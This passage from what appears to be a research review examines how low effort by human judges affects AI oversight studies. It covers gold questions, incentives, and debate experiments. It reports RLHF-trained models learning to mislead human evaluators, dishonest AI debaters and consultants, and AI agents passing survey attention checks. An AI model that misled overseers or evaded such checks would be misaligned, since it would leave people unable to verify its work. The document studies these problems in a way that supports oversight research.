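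Combining checks catches more kinds of low effort. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a dataset in which workers rated tweets in batches of 40 questions. Each batch contained one instruction check, two repeated tweets and two tweets that the researchers had already labelled as clearly offensive or clearly inoffensive. The researchers dropped any batch in which a worker got two or more of these five items wrong, which removed 12% of the data.

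### How many guessers does a pass mark let through?

Suppose each gold question has two possible answers and the pass mark is 60%. The table compares someone who guesses every answer with two careful judges, one right 55% of the time and the other 65%.

| Gold questions | Correct answers needed | Guesser passes | Careful judge passes (55% accurate) | Careful judge passes (65% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
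| 5 | 3 | 50% | 59% | 76% |
| 10 | 6 | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 12 | 25% | 41% | 76% |
| 50 | 30 | 10% | 29% | 81% |

Five questions hardly separate guessers from judges who try hard but find the task nearly impossible. Fifty questions remove most of the guessers, but they also remove 71% of those judges. An oversight study may be intended to find out how often such judges fail, and excluding them makes the remaining judges look more capable than the original group.

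Instruction checks avoid this problem because anyone who reads them can pass, but studies usually include only a few. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked Prolific workers to label the distress in Reddit posts as none, mild, or moderate-or-worse. Each set of 30 posts contained three instruction checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two. Someone choosing labels at random would avoid exclusion 26% of the time. The study also opened with ten practice posts, and workers had to agree with the researchers on at least seven. Someone guessing would pass that quiz only about 2% of the time, so it screened out guessers much better, but it could not detect people who stopped trying afterwards.

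### Choosing gold questions and a bonus so that effort pays

Researchers can also pay a bonus for passing the gold questions. The judge from the earlier examples is right 65% of the time after 80 seconds of checking. At $10 an hour, checking a batch of 100 items costs that judge $22 of time. With a 60% pass mark, checking pays the judge more than guessing only if the bonus is at least $84 with five gold questions in the batch, $44 with twenty or $31 with fifty. More gold questions allow a smaller bonus because guessers are less likely to collect it.

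In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a company that can't observe a worker's effort, so it estimates effort from *n* gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The worker knows this rule and chooses the level of effort that best balances pay against exertion.

With a fixed pass mark, adding gold questions eventually makes workers try less. Once careful workers are almost certain to pass, they can take slightly less care and still be almost certain to pass, so they reduce their effort until their accuracy is close to the pass mark. In the example, a judge facing 2,000 gold questions would pass about 97% of the time with 62% accuracy, which takes 53 seconds per item instead of 80. The study would then record an accuracy close to the pass mark, even though the judge could have done better.

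As the company adds gold questions, it has to adjust the pass mark and the pay to keep effort at the level it wants. Liu and colleagues prove that even the best such contract leaves a surprising amount of luck in who gets paid. If effort were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, *n*. When workers adjust their effort to the rule, the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), so going from 20 to 80 questions cuts it by a factor of about 2.4.

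The theory leads to two criteria for gold questions. Their answers should be nearly certain, since a wrong answer to a debatable question isn't evidence of carelessness. They should also look like the other items, so that workers treat both alike. To find such questions, Liu and colleagues use a reward model, an AI system trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and select the pairs on which it is most confident. They suggest using a few dozen to a hundred questions, because workers can learn to recognise a small set.

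In one experiment, 90 Prolific workers each chose the safer of two AI responses to each of nine prompts. Two of the nine were gold questions, and workers who got both right earned 50% more. For 45 workers, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence stating which response to select.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven items, workers who passed | Accuracy on the other seven items, workers who failed |
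|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Workers who passed the ordinary-looking gold questions were 11 points more accurate than those who failed them, compared with a gap of 7 points for the instructions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gold questions reveal workers' behaviour better. However, the difference between the two gaps could easily be chance, since its standard error would be roughly 7 points if about ten workers failed in each group. Gold questions would also be expected to produce a larger gap even if every worker tried equally hard, because people who misjudge which response is safer on two items will tend to misjudge it on the other seven. They predict accuracy better partly because they measure ability as well as effort.

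The two criteria are also hard to satisfy together in an oversight study. Researchers can be nearly certain of the answer to a hard question if an expert has checked it, but a careful judge may still get it wrong. Easy questions are fairer to careful judges, but people who skim may pass them too. The easy catch trials in the debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues had this weakness.

### Showing workers the right answers

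Gold questions can also help train workers. In the face-labelling experiments by Hettiachchi and colleagues, some workers saw the correct boxes next to their own as soon as they finished certain images. The researchers scored accuracy from 0 to 100 by how closely workers' boxes overlapped with the correct ones. Workers who received no feedback averaged 73.7, and those who received it regularly, after about one image in five, averaged 75.5.

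An improved version raised the average to 79.3. It showed workers their running score and tested them often at first, then less often. Workers who scored well earned bonuses. Those who failed a gold question had to take another, and the system blocked them after three failures in a row if their average was also too low. In a separate comparison, offering a bonus for good scores worked no better than warning workers that bad scores would exclude them from future tasks (74.7 against 75.5, not a significant difference).

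Average time per image fell from 183 seconds without feedback to 168 with the improved feedback. Workers would probably have slowed down if they had improved only by trying harder, so they may have learned what the researchers wanted. Selection could also explain part of the gain, because many workers left after a few images once they saw the feedback. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcomed this as a sign that the checks were driving some people away.

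Oversight researchers could use the same method to get judges closer to the limit of their ability. The results would then describe trained judges, who may differ a lot in accuracy and speed from people seeing the task for the first time. Workers can also recognise a gold question once they have seen its answer, and share it with others.

### How many judges fail the checks?

Failure rates in recent work on evaluating AI range from about 1%, in the study by Xu and colleagues, to 76%.

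In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how far AI models change their answers to suit a user's apparent beliefs. To validate the AI judges that scored the answers, they asked 99 Prolific workers to read some of the same answers and rate how strongly each supported a claim. Workers gave 71% of the 1,883 ratings in less time than it takes to read the text at 250 words a minute, and they passed both attention checks for only 45%. A typical item had 340 words, which would take about 82 seconds to read at that speed, but the median worker spent 49 seconds.

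Workers could pass both instruction checks without reading everything. Only 29% of ratings took at least the estimated reading time, so at least 16% of all ratings came from workers who passed both checks but answered faster than that. Those make up more than a third of the ratings from workers who passed, though some of these workers may read quickly.

Low effort also affects the comparison between human and AI judges. Among workers who passed the attention checks, a single worker's ratings correlated at 0.51 with the consensus of the others, while the AI judge's correlated at 0.72. On a second task, which required much less reading, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.82. Botas and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks partly to effort. If they are right, some of the AI judge's advantage on the first task came from people not reading.

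The 76% failure rate comes from Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*. They asked 124 Prolific workers to compare short AI-written hotel highlights with the full hotel descriptions and mark any errors. Each worker saw eight real pairs and two checks. The checks were actually very easy gold questions. In one, the highlight praised the views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Workers earned £8 an hour, plus £4.60 an hour if they passed.

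The workers' main fault was marking too many errors. Hotel experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as wrong, although the researchers had advised them to use the browser's search function. That looks like satisficing, since a proper search would have shown whether the fact was there. But if passing the attention check required marking the planted error and nothing else, some workers who failed may have been overzealous readers.

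In an earlier version of the task, workers only had to say what kind of error a highlight contained, if any. About a third failed a single check with a very prominent error. The two versions differed in several ways, so the change in task can't explain the whole difference. Still, failure rates clearly depend on the task and the check as well as on the workers, so 24% in one study can't be compared directly with 99% in another.

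### Checks that change how judges think

People who notice an attention check may become more careful afterwards. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz tested this in *It's a Trap!* (2015) by giving Mechanical Turk workers an instruction check either before or after reasoning problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Workers who saw the check first did better on the problems.

Judging an AI's persuasive but false argument is a similar problem, so an instruction check early in an oversight study may raise accuracy by putting judges on their guard. That is useful for finding out what people can do at their best, but misleading for predicting how they will oversee AI at work, where documents don't contain hidden trick questions. Checks might also make judges suspicious of everything, so that they catch more of the AI's errors but reject more of its correct answers. Researchers could measure these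 effects by giving only half of the judges an early check.

### Who is left after the exclusions?

In *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014), Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances found that passing attention checks was related to characteristics such as age and race. Excluding everyone who fails therefore changes the sample's demographics as well as its attentiveness. They recommended using several checks and reporting results separately for different levels of attention.

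Exclusions also make checking seem to take less time than it did. Botas and colleagues kept 673 of their 1,883 ratings after removing workers who failed a check, ratings from people who said they hadn't understood, and items with too few ratings left. They collected 2.8 ratings for each one they used. At 49 seconds per rating collected, each usable rating took about 137 seconds of human time. On the second task, they kept 391 of 3,082, or one in eight. A study that reports the careful judges' accuracy alongside the time for one careful judgement leaves out most of the work an employer using the same pool would have to pay for.

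A partial remedy is to publish results under several exclusion rules. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives its main estimates under three, with samples ranging from the planned 165 people down to a strict 156. But its survey software had already screened out anyone who failed an attention or bot check, so even the largest sample contains only people who passed. Researchers can compare results with and without inattentive judges only if they let those judges finish the study.

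### Judges who hand the work to an AI

Some participants now use AI to do the task for them. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used an AI model when summarising medical abstracts. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in total and found that the share of participants giving AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

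This kind of low effort can make judges look better. In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, the AI alone was 25 percentage points more accurate than the average participant. If one participant in ten had copied its answers, measured human accuracy would have risen by about 2.5 points, and the time per question would probably have fallen. When the AI is usually right, gold questions don't catch this copying and accuracy bonuses don't discourage it, as is also the case when judges copy an AI's visible verdict. Schmidtová and colleagues report that two of the models they tested, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed the check containing obvious errors that 76% of the hotel workers failed to handle correctly.

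Asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste both reduce AI use. But Xu and Malkin found that such measures didn't necessarily improve the data, perhaps because people who would have used AI put little effort into their own answers. Aquilina and colleagues banned AI, blocked known AI browsing agents and recorded when participants selected and copied text. Their screening flagged 38% of the people who started the study. A strict rule against copying also excludes some honest judges, since someone might copy a passage to look up a phrase.

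Agents that complete a whole survey on their own are harder to stop. Sean Westwood built one in 2025 that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Building it took considerable engineering, but Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues show in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) that people can now do this with ready-made software. They ran nine agents 40 times each through a survey that paid human participants £0.75, or about a dollar. Three agents ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity, and the cheapest of the others cost 4 cents per survey. The three local agents typically took five to ten minutes, so a flag for very fast answers would not have caught them.

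No single check reliably caught all nine agents. A log of paste attempts caught two agents in every run but never caught the others. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks, flagged another two in every run. The remaining five always obeyed an instruction hidden in a part of the page that people can't see. Together, these three checks would have caught every agent in every run. However, the researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. They told each agent to pose as a person of a given age and sex but did not train or tune the agents to get past these checks.

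Rilla and colleagues report that estimated use of such agents is still low on most platforms, and Xu and Malkin found no agents in their surveys. Both findings may soon be out of date, because the agents' low cost removes one of the main reasons not to use them.

Rilla and colleagues found that written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that the performance of software for detecting AI-written text fell towards chance when an agent imitated a particular kind of person. The two results are compatible, because Rilla and colleagues compared the average answers of agents and people, whereas detection software has to classify each respondent. Wang and colleagues combined several clues from respondents' behaviour, which raised the average detection score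 by 0.14 over the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Judges in oversight studies often click one of two verdicts, which leaves no writing to analyse. Researchers could ask for a sentence or two of explanation on some items and record how judges type it. These checks would take longer, but the explanations could also show whether a judge had found the faulty step or only guessed that there was one.

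## Did low effort cause the early failures of debate experiments?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They expected lies to be harder to defend than to refute, so a judge who heard both sides would tend to find the truth. Two 2022 experiments with human-written arguments found that the arguments didn't help judges. A third, from 2023, found that judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. The judges in the 2023 experiment had no time limit and different incentives, so low effort is an obvious possible explanation for the earlier failures.

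### A reading test whose difficulty depends on effort

All three experiments took their questions from the same reading test. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 four-option questions about articles and short stories, most of them several thousand words long. They wanted questions that people couldn't answer by skimming, so they tested each one on five Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker could study the question and the four answers for as long as they liked. They then had 40 seconds with the text, long enough to skim it or search for a keyword, and five more seconds to choose. Half of the questions in the final set counted as HARD, meaning that most of the five workers got them wrong.

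The workers earned $2.25 for ten questions plus 20 cents for each correct answer. The instructions encouraged them to make an educated guess when unsure and said wrong answers carried no penalty. They averaged about $3.28 per batch, while someone guessing every answer at random would have averaged $2.75 and finished much sooner. Using the full 45 seconds raised accuracy from the 25% expected from guessing to about 48%. This improvement added less than 5 cents a question to their pay, or about $3.70 an hour for the extra work.

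Guessing makes a question look harder than it is. Suppose careful skimmers would get a particular question right 70% of the time. The chance that at most two of five get it right, which makes the question HARD, is

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 16%.

If 30% of workers guess among the four options instead, average accuracy falls to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 25% = 56.5%, and the chance of a HARD label rises to 38%. For a question that careful skimmers get right only 30% of the time, guessing raises that chance only from 84% to 86%. Guessing therefore does harm mostly by adding easier questions to the HARD set. If the two kinds of question were equally common, the easier ones would make up 16% of the HARD set if nobody guessed and 31% if 30% of workers did.

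Guessing was probably less common than that. One question in each batch of ten was a gold question that a quick search could answer, and workers got 83.8% of these right. If everyone who searched got them right and guessers got a quarter right, about 22% of the answers were guesses. But a worker who tried one keyword, found nothing and guessed would have passed most of the gold questions, so the 22% doesn't include people who gave up early.

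Practice also mattered. Accuracy on the real questions rose from 39.5% in the first round of testing to 58.4% in the last, and Pang and colleagues think workers had found better ways to search. If all questions were equally difficult, that change alone would cut the chance of a HARD label from 69% to 35%. The questions may have been getting harder at the same time, because their writers earned $1.20 for each sound question that most of the hurried workers missed.

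The HARD label still reflects some real difficulty. The majority answer of three readers with unlimited time was right on 89.1% of HARD questions and 97.0% of the others. The best AI model that Pang and colleagues tested, now long outdated, scored 55.4% on the whole test and about 46% on the HARD half. Random guessing by the hurried workers couldn't have produced either gap.

### One round of arguments and 90 seconds

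Parrish and colleagues ran the first debate experiment on these questions. They reduced each question to two answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one, and hired 14 writers through the freelancing site Upwork to argue for the answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story.

The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds with the story. Over three rounds, they moved between seeing the story alone, the story with quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments, but never judged the same question twice. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments, so adding the arguments did not improve accuracy.

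The experiment was large enough to detect a useful benefit. Each version had three judges for each of 1,472 questions, or about 4,400 judgments, enough to measure a difference in accuracy to within a couple of percentage points. If a third of the judges had guessed at random in every version, an argument that raised a careful judge's accuracy by 6 points would still have raised the average by 4, and the experiment would very probably have detected that. So a general lack of effort can't easily explain the result. For low effort to explain it, judges would have had to read the quotations, which did help them, but neglect the arguments.

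Some judges may have made little effort. Two arguments of the maximum length contain about 170 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at the average adult speed. Yet the median judge took 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without them. Judges must have skipped much of the arguments or read them instead of searching the story. In a later survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, either from the start or after being misled. Workers who reported reading the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who didn't.

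Judges were also 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in the argument supporting it. Arguments for correct and incorrect answers didn't differ in length, so favoring longer ones could not have helped judges choose correctly. This looks like satisficing, a shortcut to save effort, although a longer argument may also contain more evidence.

Other results suggest that most workers were trying. For the versions with quotations, the researchers made gold questions by pairing the wrong answer with quotations or an argument about a different question, so anyone who read both sides would notice the mismatch. Median accuracy on the gold questions was 88.9%, and only 6.2% of the workers, about twelve people, did badly enough to lose access to the task. These results rule out widespread random clicking, but workers could still have been skimming, because the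 gold questions took some reading but no search of the story.

Parrish and colleagues also found that workers who spent longer per question were no more accurate. This is weak evidence that extra time didn't help, because the faster workers may have been better readers. Workers who did well in one version tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. Lasting differences in ability or effort could explain this pattern.

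A longer time limit didn't make much difference either. A separate group of 55 pilot judges, who had passed a stricter reading test, worked with limits of 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Several had complained that 60 seconds wasn't long enough to read the arguments. Accuracy rose only slightly at 90 seconds and, if anything, fell at 120. However, guessing earned far more per hour than careful work at these rates, so many judges might have stopped after a minute whatever the limit was. Parrish and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that workers rushed as much at 120 seconds as at 60, but they would have expected more variation between workers if that were true.

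The survey provides the best evidence against low effort as the main cause. Among workers shown arguments, those who said they had read them were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them. Self-reports are unreliable, but if the arguments had been useful and neglected, the workers who read them should have done better. The arguments may have contained little that helped a judge choose. The two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out mistakes in the other's case. A writer could also earn 50 cents each time a pilot judge accepted a wrong answer, but only 10 cents when one accepted a right answer.

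Some of the wrong answers may not have been tempting. The researchers had picked each one because at least three of the five hurried *QuALITY* workers chose it, because most untimed readers rated it the best decoy, or for both reasons. If five people guessed at random, some wrong answer would get three or more votes on 31% of questions. Judges who saw only the story were right on 70.2% of questions where the hurried workers alone had supplied the wrong answer, and on 62.5% where the untimed readers alone had. One would expect the opposite, since the judges were also in a hurry and the workers' wrong answers had already fooled hurried people. Parrish and colleagues had no compelling explanation, but guessing by the workers could be part of it.

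### Better judges with more time

The same group soon removed several of the reasons for low effort in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Professional writers added a rebuttal to each existing argument. The judges were Upwork freelancers. The researchers hired 32 of 144 applicants, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who performed best in a pilot.

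These judges had up to five minutes for each verdict. The researchers based this limit on the times of the 16 best pilot judges, who took a median of 73 seconds to read the quotations and any arguments, and another 117 seconds with the story. The limit was therefore generous for most questions.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with "abstain" in the middle, and their bonus depended on both their answer and their confidence. Under the first bonus scheme, a fully confident answer earned 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. Judges were more confident than the researchers wanted, so a second scheme made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 75% sure. The table gives the expected bonus per response for a judge who always uses the same confidence level.

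| What the judge does | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains without reading | 15 cents | 20 cents |
| Guesses with slight confidence | 12.5 cents | 9 cents |
| Reads, is right 80% of the time and chooses the best confidence level | 36 cents | 25.4 cents |

Both schemes made guessing a poor choice, unlike the pay in the single-turn experiment. But the second gave judges less reason to read, since a judge who was right 80% of the time earned only about 5 cents more than one who abstained without reading, compared with 21 cents more under the first. Judges who could tell which questions they had understood would have earned more than the table shows, since they could abstain on the others.

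Judges also had reasons besides money to avoid abstaining. In a survey after the pilot, several said they had avoided it because they disliked appearing indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. The researchers reassured them that they wouldn't lose the work for abstaining often. With the new scheme and these reassurances, abstentions rose from about 7% to more than 20%.

Arguments still didn't help the judges. Under the first scheme, judges who saw only quotations were right on 74.8% of their second verdicts and wrong on 17.5%. Those who had also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Under the second scheme, the share of wrong answers was almost the same without arguments (13.7%) as with them (13.3%). Excluding abstentions, none of the differences in accuracy was significant. The experiment had so few judges that it could have missed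 a moderate benefit, but the results don't suggest there was one.

Low effort in the single-turn experiment probably reduced everyone's accuracy without causing debate to fail. If judges who abstained would have been right half the time when forced to choose, the freelancers' accuracy under the first scheme was about 79% with quotations and 76% with arguments and rebuttals. The Mechanical Turk workers' accuracy was about 73% and 72%. The freelancers were better judges and had more time, and they did somewhat better in both versions, but the arguments were no more useful to them.

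### A leaderboard and a price for each extra round

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with a very different setup in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. The debaters read the whole story, but the judge saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted. The judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop.

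Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, in which they heard from only one person. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04).

The researchers paid by the hour whatever the judge's score. The incentive to be accurate was a leaderboard, which ranked judges by their average score under the rule

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores −0.15, while one who gives it 10% scores −3.32. Like the Brier score, this rule is proper.

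The deduction makes judges decide whether another round is worth having. A judge who is 90% sure has an expected score of −0.47, compared with −0.40 at 92%, so another round is worth the 0.05 deduction even if it raises the judge's confidence only from 90% to 92%. The researchers chose the deduction partly for this reason and expected judges to keep going until they were very confident or saw no point in continuing.

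In practice, judges often stopped sooner. In 33% of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, before the debaters could respond to their final reasoning. Hourly pay removed the financial reason to hurry, but Michael and colleagues suggest that they may not have accounted for the time and effort of judging another round.

The reported figures imply about 24 wrong verdicts, so early stopping affected about eight debates. One more round could have corrected at most those eight, which would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%. The researchers estimate a ceiling of 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Michael and colleagues classified only the mistakes, so their analysis doesn't show how often judges stopped equally early and were right.

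They also tagged 38% of the mistakes in debates as inattentiveness, meaning the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. A mistake could have several tags, so these shares overlap. Even motivated judges sometimes missed clear arguments, and others had too little evidence however carefully they read.

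### What else changed besides effort

The leaderboard was one of many differences between the 2023 experiment and the two before it.

| | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | 16 selected freelancers | Debaters and researchers |
| Incentive | 15 cents, plus 40 cents if right | Bonuses and penalties that depended on confidence | Hourly pay and a leaderboard |
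| Time allowed | 90 seconds | Five minutes per verdict | No limit |
| Access to the story | All of it | All of it | Only the debaters' quotations |
| Exchange | One argument for each answer | Arguments and rebuttals | As many rounds as the judge wanted, with questions |
| Compared with | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |
| Result | No gain | No gain | 84% against 74% |

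What the arguments are compared with matters as much as the judges' effort. In the 2022 experiments, arguments had to improve on the accuracy of judges who saw none but could search the story, and those judges were right about three times in four. In the 2023 experiment, judges started with almost no idea of the answer, giving each option a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. They then relied on either one person who might be lying, in consultancy, or two people who could correct each other, in debate. Debate could beat consultancy in that experiment without being better than giving judges quotations and a search box.

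Michael and colleagues also used different questions. They kept only HARD questions on which every untimed reader had agreed, and dropped those that needed just a sentence or two of context, to avoid questions that a single quotation could settle. This filter probably removed many of the easier questions that had ended up in the HARD set through guessing or haste.

Judges also had more practice. They learned the correct answer after each debate, met to discuss what had gone wrong, and knew from debating themselves how a dishonest debater might mislead them. This may have improved their skill without making them try harder.

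A further result suggests that the incentive wasn't enough by itself and that the benefit of debate depended heavily on who was arguing. The same team ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote the arguments. The judges had the same hourly pay, leaderboard and scoring rule, but debate no longer had an advantage. Judges were 78% accurate in debates and 80% accurate in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers as a consultant, which made its lies easier to spot.

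More work by the judge didn't guarantee a better verdict either. Consultancies with human experts averaged 4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 for human debates, yet judges got more of them wrong. In half of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. Even repeated requests can fail, because the consultant chooses what to quote.

### High accuracy on a flat hourly rate

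A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained even higher accuracy with no bonus. In their paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI models debated HARD questions from the same reading test, and judges again saw only the arguments and quotations. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

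The judges earned $35 an hour, including during training, about twice what Parrish and colleagues had estimated for a careful Mechanical Turk worker. They also could lose several weeks of well-paid work, and they had to write an explanation for every verdict.

Khan and colleagues screened their judges after a week of training. Thirty people judged 24 questions each without learning the correct answers. The researchers then dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose explanations they rated as poor, which left 21. They didn't screen by accuracy because they wanted a method that would work when nobody knows the right answers. They later found that ranking the judges by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

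The 88% therefore describes a selected group. If the nine who left would have been right 75% of the time, all 30 would have averaged about 84%. Screening judges by agreement, or paying them for it, can also penalise a judge who sees through an argument that fools everyone else. This matters more in consultancy, where a dishonest expert faces no opponent.

During training, Khan and colleagues first showed judges a proper quadratic score, but many thought they would do best by always giving the most confident answer possible. The researchers then removed the score, told judges to report their confidence honestly and paid them to spend an hour or two on a calibration game. A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to be honest only if they understand it, and the same may be true of the complicated bonuses in the two-turn experiment.

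Low effort explains few of the remaining errors. Judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and the researchers listed inattentiveness as a cause of a quarter of these errors. Inattentiveness therefore contributed to errors in about 3% of all debates, compared with about 6% in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the AI arguing for the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Judges on the same hourly pay were significantly less accurate in debates between weaker AIs.

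Pooling the verdicts of six judges per question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after a debate further, to as much as 98%. In principle, then, these judges could answer most of the questions. Pooling can correct errors caused by lapses of attention, but also those caused by weak transcripts, because each judge read a newly generated debate. The researchers left open which accounted for most of the gain.

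### Judges who were persuaded

The COVID-19 experiments in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* provide a different sign of effort, because judges answered before and after hearing the AI. The researchers screened 650 people on Prolific, mainly by surveying their beliefs, and selected 34 with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. After removing low-quality work, they had 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Each session took about 11 minutes and required the judge to take part in three rounds and justify the final verdict in writing.

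After judges heard the AI, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Some judges may have taken part in only one condition. They averaged 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each, which implies that all 68 contributed consultancies but only about 51 contributed debates. If the less careful judges were missing from the debates, selection could explain part of the advantage. It probably doesn't explain much, however, because accuracy before hearing the AI differed by less than 2 points between the conditions.

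When the consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave it up 51% of the time, or 61% among judges with mainstream views. A judge who paid no attention could simply have repeated the first answer, but the judges who switched did so because of what the consultant told them.

Some judges may have deferred to the AI to avoid thinking, but deference alone would have led them to abandon right and wrong answers equally often. When the consultant correctly challenged a wrong answer, 75% of judges abandoned it, 24 percentage points more than abandoned a right one. Part of that gap could come from judges who already knew the right answer and kept it. The rest suggests that judges were weighing the arguments and were sometimes persuaded by bad ones.

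## Do well-paid judges who use all their time still fail?

Low pay and short time limits made the early debate results hard to interpret. Other researchers paid judges well, dropped the careless ones and recorded how the rest spent their time. Many of these judges still failed, although the records rule out only some kinds of low effort.

### A model trained to win approval

AI companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high scores from the second. If raters miss certain errors, the training may reward the model for making them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's work harder for people to check.

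For each of two tasks, Wen and colleagues had people judge outputs from before and after the training, without being told which were which. On two-answer questions from the *QuALITY* reading test, the model chose an answer and argued for it, and judges had the full text and three minutes to decide which answer was right. On programming problems, judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write test cases and run it. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once on ratings of arguments about the same kind of question (the task-specific reward) and once on general preferences between chatbot answers.

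| Task | Judges' error rate before training | After | Wrong outputs approved before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the model's outputs were correct, but the judges got worse at checking them.

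Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 20 students with Python experience to judge the programs. After each person had done ten practice items, they kept 35 of the freelancers and 10 of the Python students. They dropped people who were very inaccurate, agreed blindly with the model, submitted reasons that looked like ChatGPT's, or wrote careless test cases. The remaining judges had to give a written reason for each verdict. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, so a judge who spent three minutes on each question would have made $30 an hour even if every verdict was wrong.

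Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so it can't explain an error rate of 58.5%. Automatic acceptance can't explain it either, if about half of the model's answers were right. On that assumption, the reported changes in approval and error rates imply that after training, judges approved about 22 percentage points more of the wrong answers and about 10 points fewer of the right ones. If judges had only become more willing to agree, they would have approved more of both.

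The rise in approved errors is harder to interpret because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and a confused judge who clicked "unsure" got credit for catching the error. Some of the rise may therefore come from judges who had never spotted the errors but found the trained model's arguments less confusing.

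### What the time records exclude

Wen and colleagues considered whether the judges had tried less hard on the trained model's outputs. On the reading task, judges used the full three minutes for outputs from both before and after the model's training. On the programming task, they averaged 558 seconds on the trained model's outputs, up from 540 before training, and wrote slightly more test cases, which were also more varied. Error rates rose for 71% of the readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

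This is good evidence that effort didn't fall between the two conditions, at least for the programs. The evidence is weaker for the reading task, because the measure reached its maximum in both conditions and so couldn't show a difference. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which take an average adult 16 minutes to read, so a judge could read less than a fifth of one in three minutes. Readers without a time limit had answered most *QuALITY* questions correctly, so the judges' failure partly reflects a limit that the researchers chose. At these judges' pay of about $45 an hour, a full reading would have cost about $12 per question.

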